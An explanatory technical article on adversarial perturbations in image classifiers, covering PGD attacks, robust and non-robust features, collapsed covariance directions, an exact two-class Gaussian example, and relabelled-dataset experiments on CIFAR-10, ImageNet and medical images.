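# Robust and non-robust representations: the geometry of adversarial perturbations and its link to collapsed feature directions

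## Background: perturbations, features, representations and covariance

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network err. For example, changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too slight for a person to notice can make a network that had classified it correctly assign it to a wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the effect in deep networks since about 2013 and still disagree about its cause. One explanation is that images contain patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Another is based on the geometry of the network's internal activations, particularly the directions in which they hardly vary between ordinary images. Whether the two explanations describe the same phenomenon is an open question.

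### The perturbation and its budget

The input x is a long list of pixel values, and the attacker adds a perturbation δ to it, so the attacked input is x + δ. The attacker's budget ε is an upper limit on the size of δ in a stated norm (a way of measuring the length of a vector). The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

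Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. A max-norm budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker shift every red, green and blue value at once by up to eight levels, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. In CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 3,072 values, and shifting all of them by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The usual Euclidean budget for these images is 0.5, which lets the attacker shift every value by little more than two levels or a single value by half its range, so results for the two norms are not interchangeable.

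Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can matter. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the sum by εmn. This change grows with the number of inputs, while the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the sum changes by 0.96. Random shifts of the same size typically change it by only about 0.017, because they are not coordinated with the weights and mostly cancel.

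### Finding the perturbation, and training against it

To coordinate the shifts in a real network, an attacker uses the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's prediction is. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the main tool for both attack and defence. From a random starting point within the budget, PGD repeats three steps:

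1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
2. Move every value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
3. Return any value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted one.

Under a Euclidean budget, the second step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and the third shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer than ε. With one iteration of step size ε and no random start, the max-norm method reduces to the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

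An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class to make the network predict any wrong class. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t to make the network predict t. AutoAttack, now the common test of robustness, combines both kinds. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts as an untargeted and a targeted variant of PGD, a targeted attack called FAB, and Square Attack.

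Standard training fits a network to clean inputs by minimising its average loss. Adversarial training fits it to inputs perturbed against it during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a problem with two layers,

minimise over θ the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training then proceeds on the perturbed images. Random noise is no substitute. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained with random shifts of every pixel still misclassified 86.2% of one-step adversarial images, against 17.9% after adversarial training. One-step attacks are themselves a weak basis for training, though: with larger budgets, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on them had no resistance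 to PGD.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Their network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. With standard training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images. This budget is still the usual one, and results have improved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard and found average accuracies of 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reached 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the images under attack. The 2017 and 2026 robust accuracies are not directly comparable because AutoAttack is a broader test than 20 steps of PGD.

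### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave the data-centred account its formal terms. They treat a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that takes an input and returns a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data. With E for the average over the data:

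- A feature is useful if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, which means that it correlates with the correct label on ordinary data.
- A useful feature is robust if E[ inf y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where inf stands for the lowest value that any δ within the budget can force.
- A useful feature is non-robust if no γ ≥ 0 satisfies that condition, so that an attacker can destroy or reverse the correlation.

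An invented example with two input values illustrates the definitions. Suppose the value a equals the label in 90% of cases and its opposite in the rest, while the value b always equals 0.01 times the label. The feature f(x) = a has a usefulness of 0.8. The feature f(x) = b/0.01 has a usefulness of 1, so standard training favors it. With a max-norm budget of 0.03, an attacker can lower the first feature's correlation with the label only to 0.77, but can push the second's from 1 to −2. With a budget of 0.005, the second feature would keep a correlation of 0.5 and count as robust. Whether a feature is non-robust therefore depends on the budget and norm, and the term describes an average over the data rather than each individual input.

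Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition of a useful, non-robust feature also covers functions that merely mix a robust, useful signal with a non-robust, useless one. They argue that their experiments, in which networks learned from relabelled images, rule out such mixtures as the explanation. They also accept that some adversarial perturbations may not exploit any useful feature. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, and so overlap with the robust features that respond to the whole pattern.

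### Representations and the Jacobian

An image passes through a network's layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The representation of an image x, usually written h(x), is the vector of activations in a stated layer, by default the last hidden layer. A linear readout turns h(x) into a score for each class. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) writes these scores as Wh(x) + b, where each row of the matrix W holds one class's weights. The network's prediction is the class with the highest score.

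Ilyas et al. and later Springer et al. count each unit of this layer as one feature. More generally, any unit vector v in representation space is a feature direction, and the corresponding feature is the function that maps an image x to the number v·h(x). A function of the image such as "how furry is the animal" can be useful or robust without any network, whereas a direction exists only in a particular layer of a particular network. Some functions of the image correspond to no single direction in that layer.

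The representation shift is the difference between the perturbed and the clean representation, Δh = h(x + δ) − h(x). Since the readout is linear, the scores change by exactly WΔh. To make class k overtake the correct class c, the shift must satisfy

(w_k − w_c)·Δh > the lead that class c had over class k on the clean image,

where w_k and w_c are the two rows of W. A large shift at right angles to w_k − w_c changes nothing between those two classes, however dramatic it looks in representation space.

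The layers between the input and the representation are not linear, but for small changes Δh ≈ Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. This matrix has one row per unit of the representation and one column per input value, and each entry records how fast that unit responds to that input value. The sensitivity of a direction v is how far a perturbation within the budget ε can move the representation along v. To first order, it is ε‖Jᵀv‖₂ under a Euclidean budget, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged. Under a max-norm budget, it is ε times the sum of the absolute entries of Jᵀv. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, derive the Euclidean form for networks that predict brain responses. They warn that it can fail for perturbations of finite size, where the network's curvature changes both the best direction and the distance achieved. They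 use it to probe local geometry, not to predict the strength of an attack.

### Covariance and collapsed directions

Sensitivity concerns what an attacker can do. Covariance concerns what ordinary data do. Take four points in a plane: (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Their mean is the origin. Each coordinate has a variance of 5, and the two coordinates have a covariance of 4, the average of their products, which is positive because they tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix puts the variances on the diagonal and the covariance off it:

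| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Coordinate 2 | 4 | 5 |

The cloud is long along one diagonal of the plane and thin along the other. The eigenvectors of the matrix point along these diagonals, and the eigenvalues, 9 and 1, are the variances along them. In a layer with 512 units, the cloud has 512 such axes. A direction is collapsed if the stated covariance gives it almost no variance compared with the other directions.

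The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … into an effective number of dimensions:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio is 16/4 = 4 for eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1), and 1.0609/1.0003, about 1.06, for (1, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Both matrices have rank 4, the strict count of non-zero eigenvalues, which is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a softer count. The paper also shows that the measured ratio is too low when the sample is small. Under simplifying assumptions, if every unit is recorded, 1/(measured value) ≈ 1/(true value) + 1/(number of inputs), so a true dimension of 100 measured on 100 images appears as about 50. If the mean is not subtracted, the ratio partly measures how far the cloud lies from zero. In the text embeddings that *How Strong Is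 the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) analyses, the mean direction dominates the uncentred spectrum. A low ratio does not show which directions have little variance, or whether the readout uses them.

In classification, one also has to choose which covariance matrix to use. The total covariance Σ_T measures the spread of all representations around their common mean, the within-class covariance Σ_W measures the spread around each class's own mean, and the between-class covariance Σ_B measures the spread of the class means. As Papyan and colleagues set out, Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W. Suppose two equally large classes have means at (5, 0) and (−5, 0), and within each class the variance is 0.01 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The first axis is collapsed under Σ_W, but it dominates under Σ_T, with a variance of 25.01. An attack that moves a point from one class to the other has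 to move it along this axis, so whether the attack follows a collapsed direction depends on the matrix. Neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues named, is an extreme case in which, late in training, the representations of each class contract to their mean and the class means lie at equal, maximal angles. One can also compute any of these matrices on inputs instead of representations, or on attacked instead of clean data, and the collapsed directions may differ each time.

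A direction with low variance can be easy or hard to move. Consider two independent input values, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 0.01. A unit that multiplies the first value by 0.1 has a variance of 0.01, and so does a unit that multiplies the second by 10. Under a Euclidean budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the first unit by 0.01 and the second by 1, a hundred times as far. A collapsed direction is therefore vulnerable only where the network amplifies something that hardly varies in the data, and is among the hardest to move where the network has simply damped a signal.

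Rival explanations of adversarial vulnerability point to other parts of the network. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, list earlier candidates that include the shape of decision boundaries, non-robust features, large Jacobians and large singular values of the weight matrices (the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs). In models that take both images and text, they find that attacks tend to turn representations towards directions that the next weight matrix almost cancels. These directions are weak in the weights, but data may vary a great deal along them, so the finding does not settle whether collapsed feature covariance explains the vulnerability. That depends on whether an attack moves representations further along collapsed directions than a random change of the same size would and, if so, whether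 the attack succeeds because of the collapse or would succeed without it.

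## A two-class Gaussian problem that can be solved exactly

For two classes that follow normal distributions, we can calculate the best classifier, attack and defence exactly, and so see when a low-variance direction leaves a classifier vulnerable. The example below is hypothetical, and its figures come from direct calculation, not from a published experiment. Σ is the covariance of clean inputs within each class unless another covariance is named.

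### The worked example

Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the two classes are equally common. The mean is μ = (1, 0.2) for class y = +1 and (−1, −0.2) for class y = −1. Within each class, the coordinates are independent, with variances of 1 for x₁ and 0.01 for x₂, so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1. The coordinate x₂ is the better predictor because its class means, though only 0.4 apart, are separated by four standard deviations, compared with two for x₁.

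As *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) notes, the best classifier for clean data of this kind is Fisher's linear discriminant, which sums the inputs with weights w = Σ⁻¹μ. Here, dividing each feature's mean by its variance gives w = (1, 20), so the classifier predicts +1 whenever x₁ + 20x₂ is positive. For inputs from the class +1, this score has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. The mean is 5/√5 ≈ 2.24 standard deviations above zero, so the classifier is right 98.7% of the time.

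The shortest change that moves the class mean to the boundary is (−0.012, −0.249), with length 0.25. It lowers x₂ from 0.2 to −0.049 and barely changes x₁. With a Euclidean budget of 0.25, an attacker can lower the score of any input by 0.25 × √401 ≈ 5.01, slightly more than the average margin of 5, so accuracy falls to about 50%. The same budget lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses only x₁ from 84.1% to 77.3%.

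### From a feature direction to a change in the input

In a network, the readout acts on the representation h(x), so a feature direction has to be carried back to the input before one can see what an attack on it looks like. Let u be a feature direction and J the Jacobian. To first order, a perturbation δ moves the feature u·h(x) by

u·(Jδ) = w·δ, where w = Jᵀu.

The vector w has one entry per input value, so for an image classifier one can display it as an image. Only the part of δ that lies along w moves the feature, and anything at right angles to w uses up budget without effect. The smallest Euclidean change that moves the feature by t is therefore

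δ = t w / |w|²,

where |w| is the Euclidean length of w. This change has length |t|/|w|, in agreement with the sensitivity ε|w| for a budget of ε. With w = (1, 20) and t = −5, the formula gives the change (−0.012, −0.249) of the example. Under a max-norm budget, the same feature direction instead appears in the image as a dense pattern of equal shifts, with signs that follow w.

An attack on one feature usually moves others as well, because the representation shifts by Jδ = t JJᵀu/|w|², which points along u only if u is an eigenvector of JJᵀ. The measured shift can therefore spread over many directions even if the attacker targeted only one.

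For a linear map h(x) = Jx, the feature's variance within a class is wᵀΣw, and its natural spread is the square root of that. Dividing what the attacker can do by what the data do gives the ratio

r = ε|w| / √(wᵀΣw),

the number of natural standard deviations by which the attacker can move the feature. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the inputs along their principal axes and w₁, w₂, … the components of w along the same axes, then r² is ε² divided by an average of the λs, each weighted by the square of its component of w. The ratio is largest when w lies along the axis where the inputs vary least. In the example it can range from 0.25 to 2.5.

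The ratio also gives the accuracy under attack. Let s = w·μ/√(wᵀΣw) be the number of standard deviations between the average score and zero, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. Clean accuracy is then Φ(s), and accuracy under attack is Φ(s − r):

| Classifier | s | r at ε = 0.25 | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ only | 1.00 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 77.3% |
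| x₂ only | 2.00 | 2.50 | 97.7% | 30.9% |
| x₁ + 20x₂ | 2.24 | 2.24 | 98.7% | 49.9% |

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) derives a similar subtraction from the definitions of usefulness and robustness. Under a Euclidean budget, the robust usefulness of a linear feature is its correlation with the label minus the ratio of ε|w| to the feature's spread. Goh calculates the spread from the total covariance, so it includes the distance between the classes. Under attack, the usefulness of x₁ falls from 0.71 to 0.53 and that of x₂ falls from 0.89 to −0.22, which makes x₂ a useful, non-robust feature in the terms of Ilyas et al.

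### When a collapsed direction does not matter

The ratio r stays small when a feature has low variance only because the network has damped a widely varying signal. The feature covariance alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a collapsed feature direction is easy to move; we also need to know where its w lies in input space.

An attack along a direction works only if the readout also uses that direction. Suppose the inputs include a value x₃ with a standard deviation of 0.001 and the same mean in both classes. An attacker can move x₃ by 250 standard deviations, but the best classifier gives it a weight of 0/0.000001 = 0, so the move doesn't change the classifier's output.

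That changes if the classifier must estimate the means from data. With 10,000 training examples, the estimated mean of x₃ is typically off by about 0.00001, and dividing this error by the tiny variance produces a weight of about 10. If the other weights are exact, clean accuracy remains 98.7%, but attacked accuracy falls from 49.9% to 39.5%. Collapse here makes the classifier more vulnerable through a direction that is useless for predicting the class, so a link between vulnerability and collapsed directions is not by itself evidence for non-robust features.

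Deep networks can also make errors that involve no useful feature, though not necessarily for this reason. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between models and contain no non-robust features that another network could learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes an ensemble-based measure for separating such examples from attacks that do manipulate non-robust features.

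### The best defence depends on the attacker's norm

Ignoring x₂ is not the best defence against a Euclidean attacker. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that the lowest achievable error under attack equals the lowest clean error after the attacker shifts the two class means towards each other by a fixed vector z within the budget. The attacker chooses z to minimise the number of standard deviations between the means. A linear classifier achieves this lowest error, so no curved boundary can do better.

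For a Euclidean budget, Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the optimal weights as

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ|(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ| = ε.

The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so τ works like extra variance added to every direction. This has the most effect where the variance is small. In the example τ is about 0.194, which raises the variance of x₁ from 1 to 1.194 and that of x₂ from 0.01 to 0.204. The weights become proportional to (1, 1.17), and the classifier scores 89.0% on clean data and 80.1% under attack, both higher than the scores of the classifier that uses only x₁. The attacker's best shift is z = (0.162, 0.190), which nearly erases the difference between the classes in x₂ and uses the rest of the budget on x₁.

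Under a max-norm budget of 0.25, however, dropping x₂ is optimal. Bhagoji and colleagues show for unit variances that the attacker subtracts up to the budget from each component of the mean. The same solution holds for independent coordinates with unequal variances. The attack leaves a mean of (0.75, 0), so x₂ no longer helps distinguish the classes, and the best attainable accuracy is 77.3%.

The conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears if the attacker's limit instead scales with the spread of the data in each direction. A budget of 0.25 then means a quarter of a standard deviation, so the attacker can move x₁ by 0.25 but x₂ only by 0.025. The weights (1, 20) are now optimal at every budget, and accuracy falls only from 98.7% to 97.6%. Bhagoji and colleagues concluded that useful but non-robust features arise from a mismatch between the attacker's norm and the geometry of the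 data. A low-variance direction is therefore dangerous only when the attacker's budget permits changes along it that are large compared with the spread of the data in that direction.

Accuracy and robustness can conflict even without a mismatch. With equal variances in all directions, the optimal weights point along μ for any Euclidean budget. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) reports no trade-off in this setting when the classes are equally common. When one class is more common, the best boundary moves as the budget grows, so no classifier is best on both clean and attacked data.

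In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) used separate matrices for the variance of the data, the attacker's perturbations and the protection applied in training. They found that training can defend some vulnerable directions without losing accuracy, but that defending others reduces it.

### The three theorems of Ilyas et al.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed the same kind of data, two classes with means ±μ and a shared covariance Σ, but changed the objectives of both the learner and the attacker. Their learner estimates the mean and covariance by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable, and then classifies with the weights Σ⁻¹μ. Their attacker tries to make each input improbable under the learned distribution of its own class. For class +1, the best perturbation is (λΣ − I)⁻¹(x − μ),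 where λ depends on the budget. It pushes an input away from its own class mean, especially along directions of low variance, but not necessarily towards the other class. In the worked example, an input of class +1 with x₂ = 0.3 moves up, further into its own side.

**Vulnerability as a mismatch.** For the first theorem, a penalty of strength C on the size of δ replaces the fixed budget. (The statement writes the plain norm, but the proof uses its square.) The attack then raises the loss of the standard learner by

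tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

up to a constant factor, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and d the number of input values. C has to exceed one over the smallest variance. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all directions have the same variance, that is, when the data's own measure of distance agrees with the Euclidean norm. With C = 200, the formula gives 3.01 for variances of 1 and 0.01 but only 0.04 for two variances of 0.505.

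The class mean does not appear in this formula, so a direction such as x₃, along which the classes do not differ, raises the loss as much as an equally narrow direction that separates them perfectly. The theorem links low variance to a drop in likelihood, but this drop leads to misclassification only if the classifier gives the direction some weight.

**What robust training does to the covariance.** When the learner trains against this attacker, it still learns the true mean, but its covariance becomes

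Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ).

With no attack, 1/λ is zero and Σ_r equals Σ. As the attack budget grows, 1/λ grows, and the learned covariance moves towards a multiple of the identity. The learned variance along the narrow directions is therefore much larger than the true variance. Ilyas and colleagues prove this for sufficiently small budgets and for a relaxed problem, in which the attacker only has to stay within the budget on average.

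In the worked example, solving the relaxed problem with a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.25 gives learned variances of about 1.16 and 0.115. The resulting classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2.02) and is 91.6% accurate on clean data and 79.5% accurate under an ordinary Euclidean attack of length 0.25. The best possible accuracy under this attack is 80.1%, so robust likelihood training comes close to the optimum here, even though the perturbations it trains on are not chosen to cause misclassification.

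The gradient of a linear classifier with respect to its input is the weight vector. By the third theorem, robust training reduces the largest angle that this gradient can form with the line between the class means, over all possible positions of the means. In the worked example, the angle falls from 76 to 52 degrees, and the largest possible angle falls from 79 to 55. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation for an earlier observation that the gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. In their explanation, the gradient of a robust classifier points more nearly from one class to the other and less along whatever direction happens to be narrow.

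### Where deep networks depart from the model

The main difference from a deep network is that the linear problem's features are fixed in advance. Its narrow directions belong to the inputs, and training only decides how much weight to give them. A deep network also learns J, which varies from input to input, so training affects both how the representation varies and how easily an attacker can move it. The network may contract its representations within each class even when the images vary widely. The theorems are about the covariance of the inputs, so they do not establish that collapse in the feature covariance causes vulnerability.

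The proofs also assume that the covariance is diagonal, after the inputs are rotated to make their values uncorrelated, and that the distribution is known exactly. Photographs do not form two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, and image classifiers minimise a classification loss instead of fitting a mean and a covariance. A single narrow axis as informative as x₂ may also be rare. Goh found no principal component of truck and frog photographs that was clearly both useful and non-robust, and had to combine many weak ones to construct such a feature.

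The Gaussian problem also differs from image classification in what counts as an error. The weights (1, 20) define the boundary where both classes are equally probable, so once an attack moves an input across it, the other class is the better guess, even for someone who knows the distribution exactly. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, still shows a cat after the attack. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) studies "consistent" attacks, which change a classifier's prediction but not the best guess. None exists against the classifier x₁ + 20x₂, because it always predicts the more probable class. They do exist against the more robust classifier that uses only x₁. Moving (0.1, 0.2) to (−0.1, 0.2) changes its prediction, although +1 is still by far the more probable class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that the standard of similarity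 comes from outside the data and call adversarial examples a fundamentally human phenomenon. On their account, a network that uses a narrow but predictive direction has learned the data correctly, and its answer is wrong only by a human standard that the training objective did not include.

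## Image datasets relabelled so that only non-robust features predict

In the Gaussian problem, it is clear which coordinate predicts the class and how far an attacker can move it. Nobody has a list of such features for photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data instead of identifying the features. They made datasets in which only robust features, or only non-robust ones, would predict the label. They then trained new networks on these datasets in the standard way and tested them on ordinary photographs.

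### The robust dataset

The first experiment tries to remove non-robust features from CIFAR-10. It starts with an adversarially trained network, a ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer image classifier) with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. For each training image x, Ilyas and colleagues did the following:

1. They picked another training image at random as a starting point.
2. They changed its pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent to make ‖h(x_r) − h(x)‖₂ as small as possible, where x_r is the image under construction and h the robust network's representation.
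3. They stored the finished image x_r with the label of x.

If x shows a frog and the starting image shows a truck, the finished image is labelled "frog" and produces nearly the same activations in the robust network as x does. Any remaining features of the truck cannot help predict "frog", because the starting image was chosen at random. The method assumes that the descent does not change features that the robust network does not use.

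As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built a second dataset by matching the representations of a network with standard training. They then measured accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean | Attack of length 0.25 | Attack of length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
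| Standard, images matched to the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset gave a network with considerable robustness, even though the training included no adversarial examples. The control network had almost none, so the robustness comes from the network whose representations the images match, not from the matching procedure. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset.

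The new network is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because of overfitting and partly because the constructed images differ from real ones. Under attacks of length 0.25, a network trained on the robust dataset correctly classified 77.3% of its training images, 62.5% of new images built the same way and 48.3% of ordinary test photographs.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment in 2026 with max-norm attacks and found a much wider gap. At a budget of 3/255, the network trained on the robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy, compared with 3.7% after standard training and 83.2% after adversarial training. At the usual budget of 8/255, it kept 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept 61.6%.

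### Perturbing an image and changing its label

The second experiment makes non-robust features the only ones that predict correctly. Ilyas and colleagues used a network with standard training to perturb each training image towards a target class t, with 100 steps of targeted PGD and the perturbation limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. They then labelled the perturbed image t. To a person, the result looks like the original photograph with a wrong label.

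They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, t is equally likely to be any class, so the object in the photograph gives no information about the label. In the fixed-target set, t is always the next class in the list. Birds become "cats", cats become "deer", and so on. Networks trained on either set classified unmodified test photographs far better than chance, which is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 11% for Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine animal categories:

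| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 2026 replication reached 62.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. The effect therefore replicated, though the fixed-target accuracy was about ten points lower than in the original study.

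The fixed-target set is the stricter test, even though networks trained on it score lower. In this set, every image labelled "cat" shows a bird that the attack has pushed slightly towards "cat". A network that learned from the visible objects would label the birds in the test set as cats and get nearly every test photograph wrong. An accuracy of 43.7% is possible only if the network learned something from the perturbations that also predicts the class of unaltered photographs.

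A network trained on the random-target set could still be learning from robust features, because the perturbations also move those features a little. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can change by at most 0.1. Random labels make its correlation with the label zero, but an attack towards the new label can raise the correlation to 0.1, and a network can learn from that. If every cat is instead relabelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the same attack leaves a correlation of −0.9, so a network that learned to use this feature would be pushed towards the wrong answer on correctly labelled images.

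Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested whether robust features still help predict the new labels, using a linear classifier restricted to ten robust features. After training on the random-target set, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After training on the fixed-target set, it classified 6.8% correctly, which is below chance. The total accuracy to compare with the 23.5% is 63.3% for CIFAR-10, but Goh uses 88%, which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. The leak could also be larger than Goh's estimate, since a deep network can use robust features that a linear classifier cannot.

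The fixed-target result also rules out mixed features, which Goh pointed to in another comment, as an explanation. These features combine a robust, useful signal with a non-robust, useless one, and an attack would flip only the useless part. The useful part would still indicate the original class, so a network that learned to pair it with the new label would fail on the test set.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the networks on images with shifted labels, where "cat" is the right answer for a bird. The fixed-target network scored 43.7% with the true labels and 16.2% with the shifted ones. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations instead, the scores were 5.8% and 65.5%. The network trained on those images had learned to match the visible objects to their wrong labels, because the perturbations contained too little non-robust signal to outweigh the visible features.

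Networks do not prefer non-robust features in every setting. Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment with a smaller network, an 18-layer ResNet, and ordinary PGD. With a Euclidean budget of 2.5, the network scored 33.2% with the true labels and 27.3% with the shifted ones. With a max-norm budget of 8/255, it scored 23.7% with the true labels and 40.4% with the shifted ones, so it relied more on the visible objects than on the non-robust features. The 23.7% is still well above what a network would score if it had learned only from the visible objects.

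### Biomedical images

These results all concern photographs of everyday objects and animals. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) applied the random-target method to five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). The images were 32 by 32 pixels, and the perturbations had a max-norm budget of 4/255.

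Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial images scored well above chance on all five test sets. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies) was 59.2% on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. The study has no fixed-target set, so some of this accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations.

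Mouton and colleagues then asked how much a network loses without non-robust features. They compared standard training with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. They also tested both networks on images with artificial corruptions such as blur, noise and changes in contrast:

| Dataset and training | Clean test images | Corrupted test images |
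|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| OctMNIST, standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.6% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on every dataset, by between 2 and 12 points, and improved accuracy on corrupted images on every dataset except PneumoniaMNIST. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained networks kept between 57% and 74%, while the others kept almost nothing. Mouton and colleagues attribute the losses on corrupted images to non-robust features. The evidence is indirect, because adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses, and it may make the network less sensitive to noise and blur in general. The study did not test images from other hospitals or scanners, on which the two kinds of training could compare differently.

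### Whether the signal comes from the images or from the network

The network that supplies the perturbations has learned from correctly labelled photographs. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that this knowledge passes into the relabelled data and that the new network recovers it, a process called distillation. To show that learning from errors doesn't require perturbations, Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs (passes through the data), until it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

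In an even odder experiment, Wallace used a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST to label photographs of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on these photographs and labels, with no images of digits, classified 91.0% of the MNIST test digits correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues agree that the new network acquires features from the old one, and say that this is their own hypothesis. The new network could have gained accuracy from the old network's vulnerable features only if those features predict the class of new photographs. The errors in Wallace's experiment may also reflect useful features. For example, a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will misclassify a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network trained on that label can learn the same association.

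Wallace's objection is also weaker for the fixed-target set because its labels, unlike those in his data, follow a fixed rule. Without the perturbations, a network trained on this set would learn only to name the next class and would score close to zero. Wallace shows that learning from wrong labels does not require perturbations in general, but the accuracy of a network trained on the fixed-target set still has to come from them.

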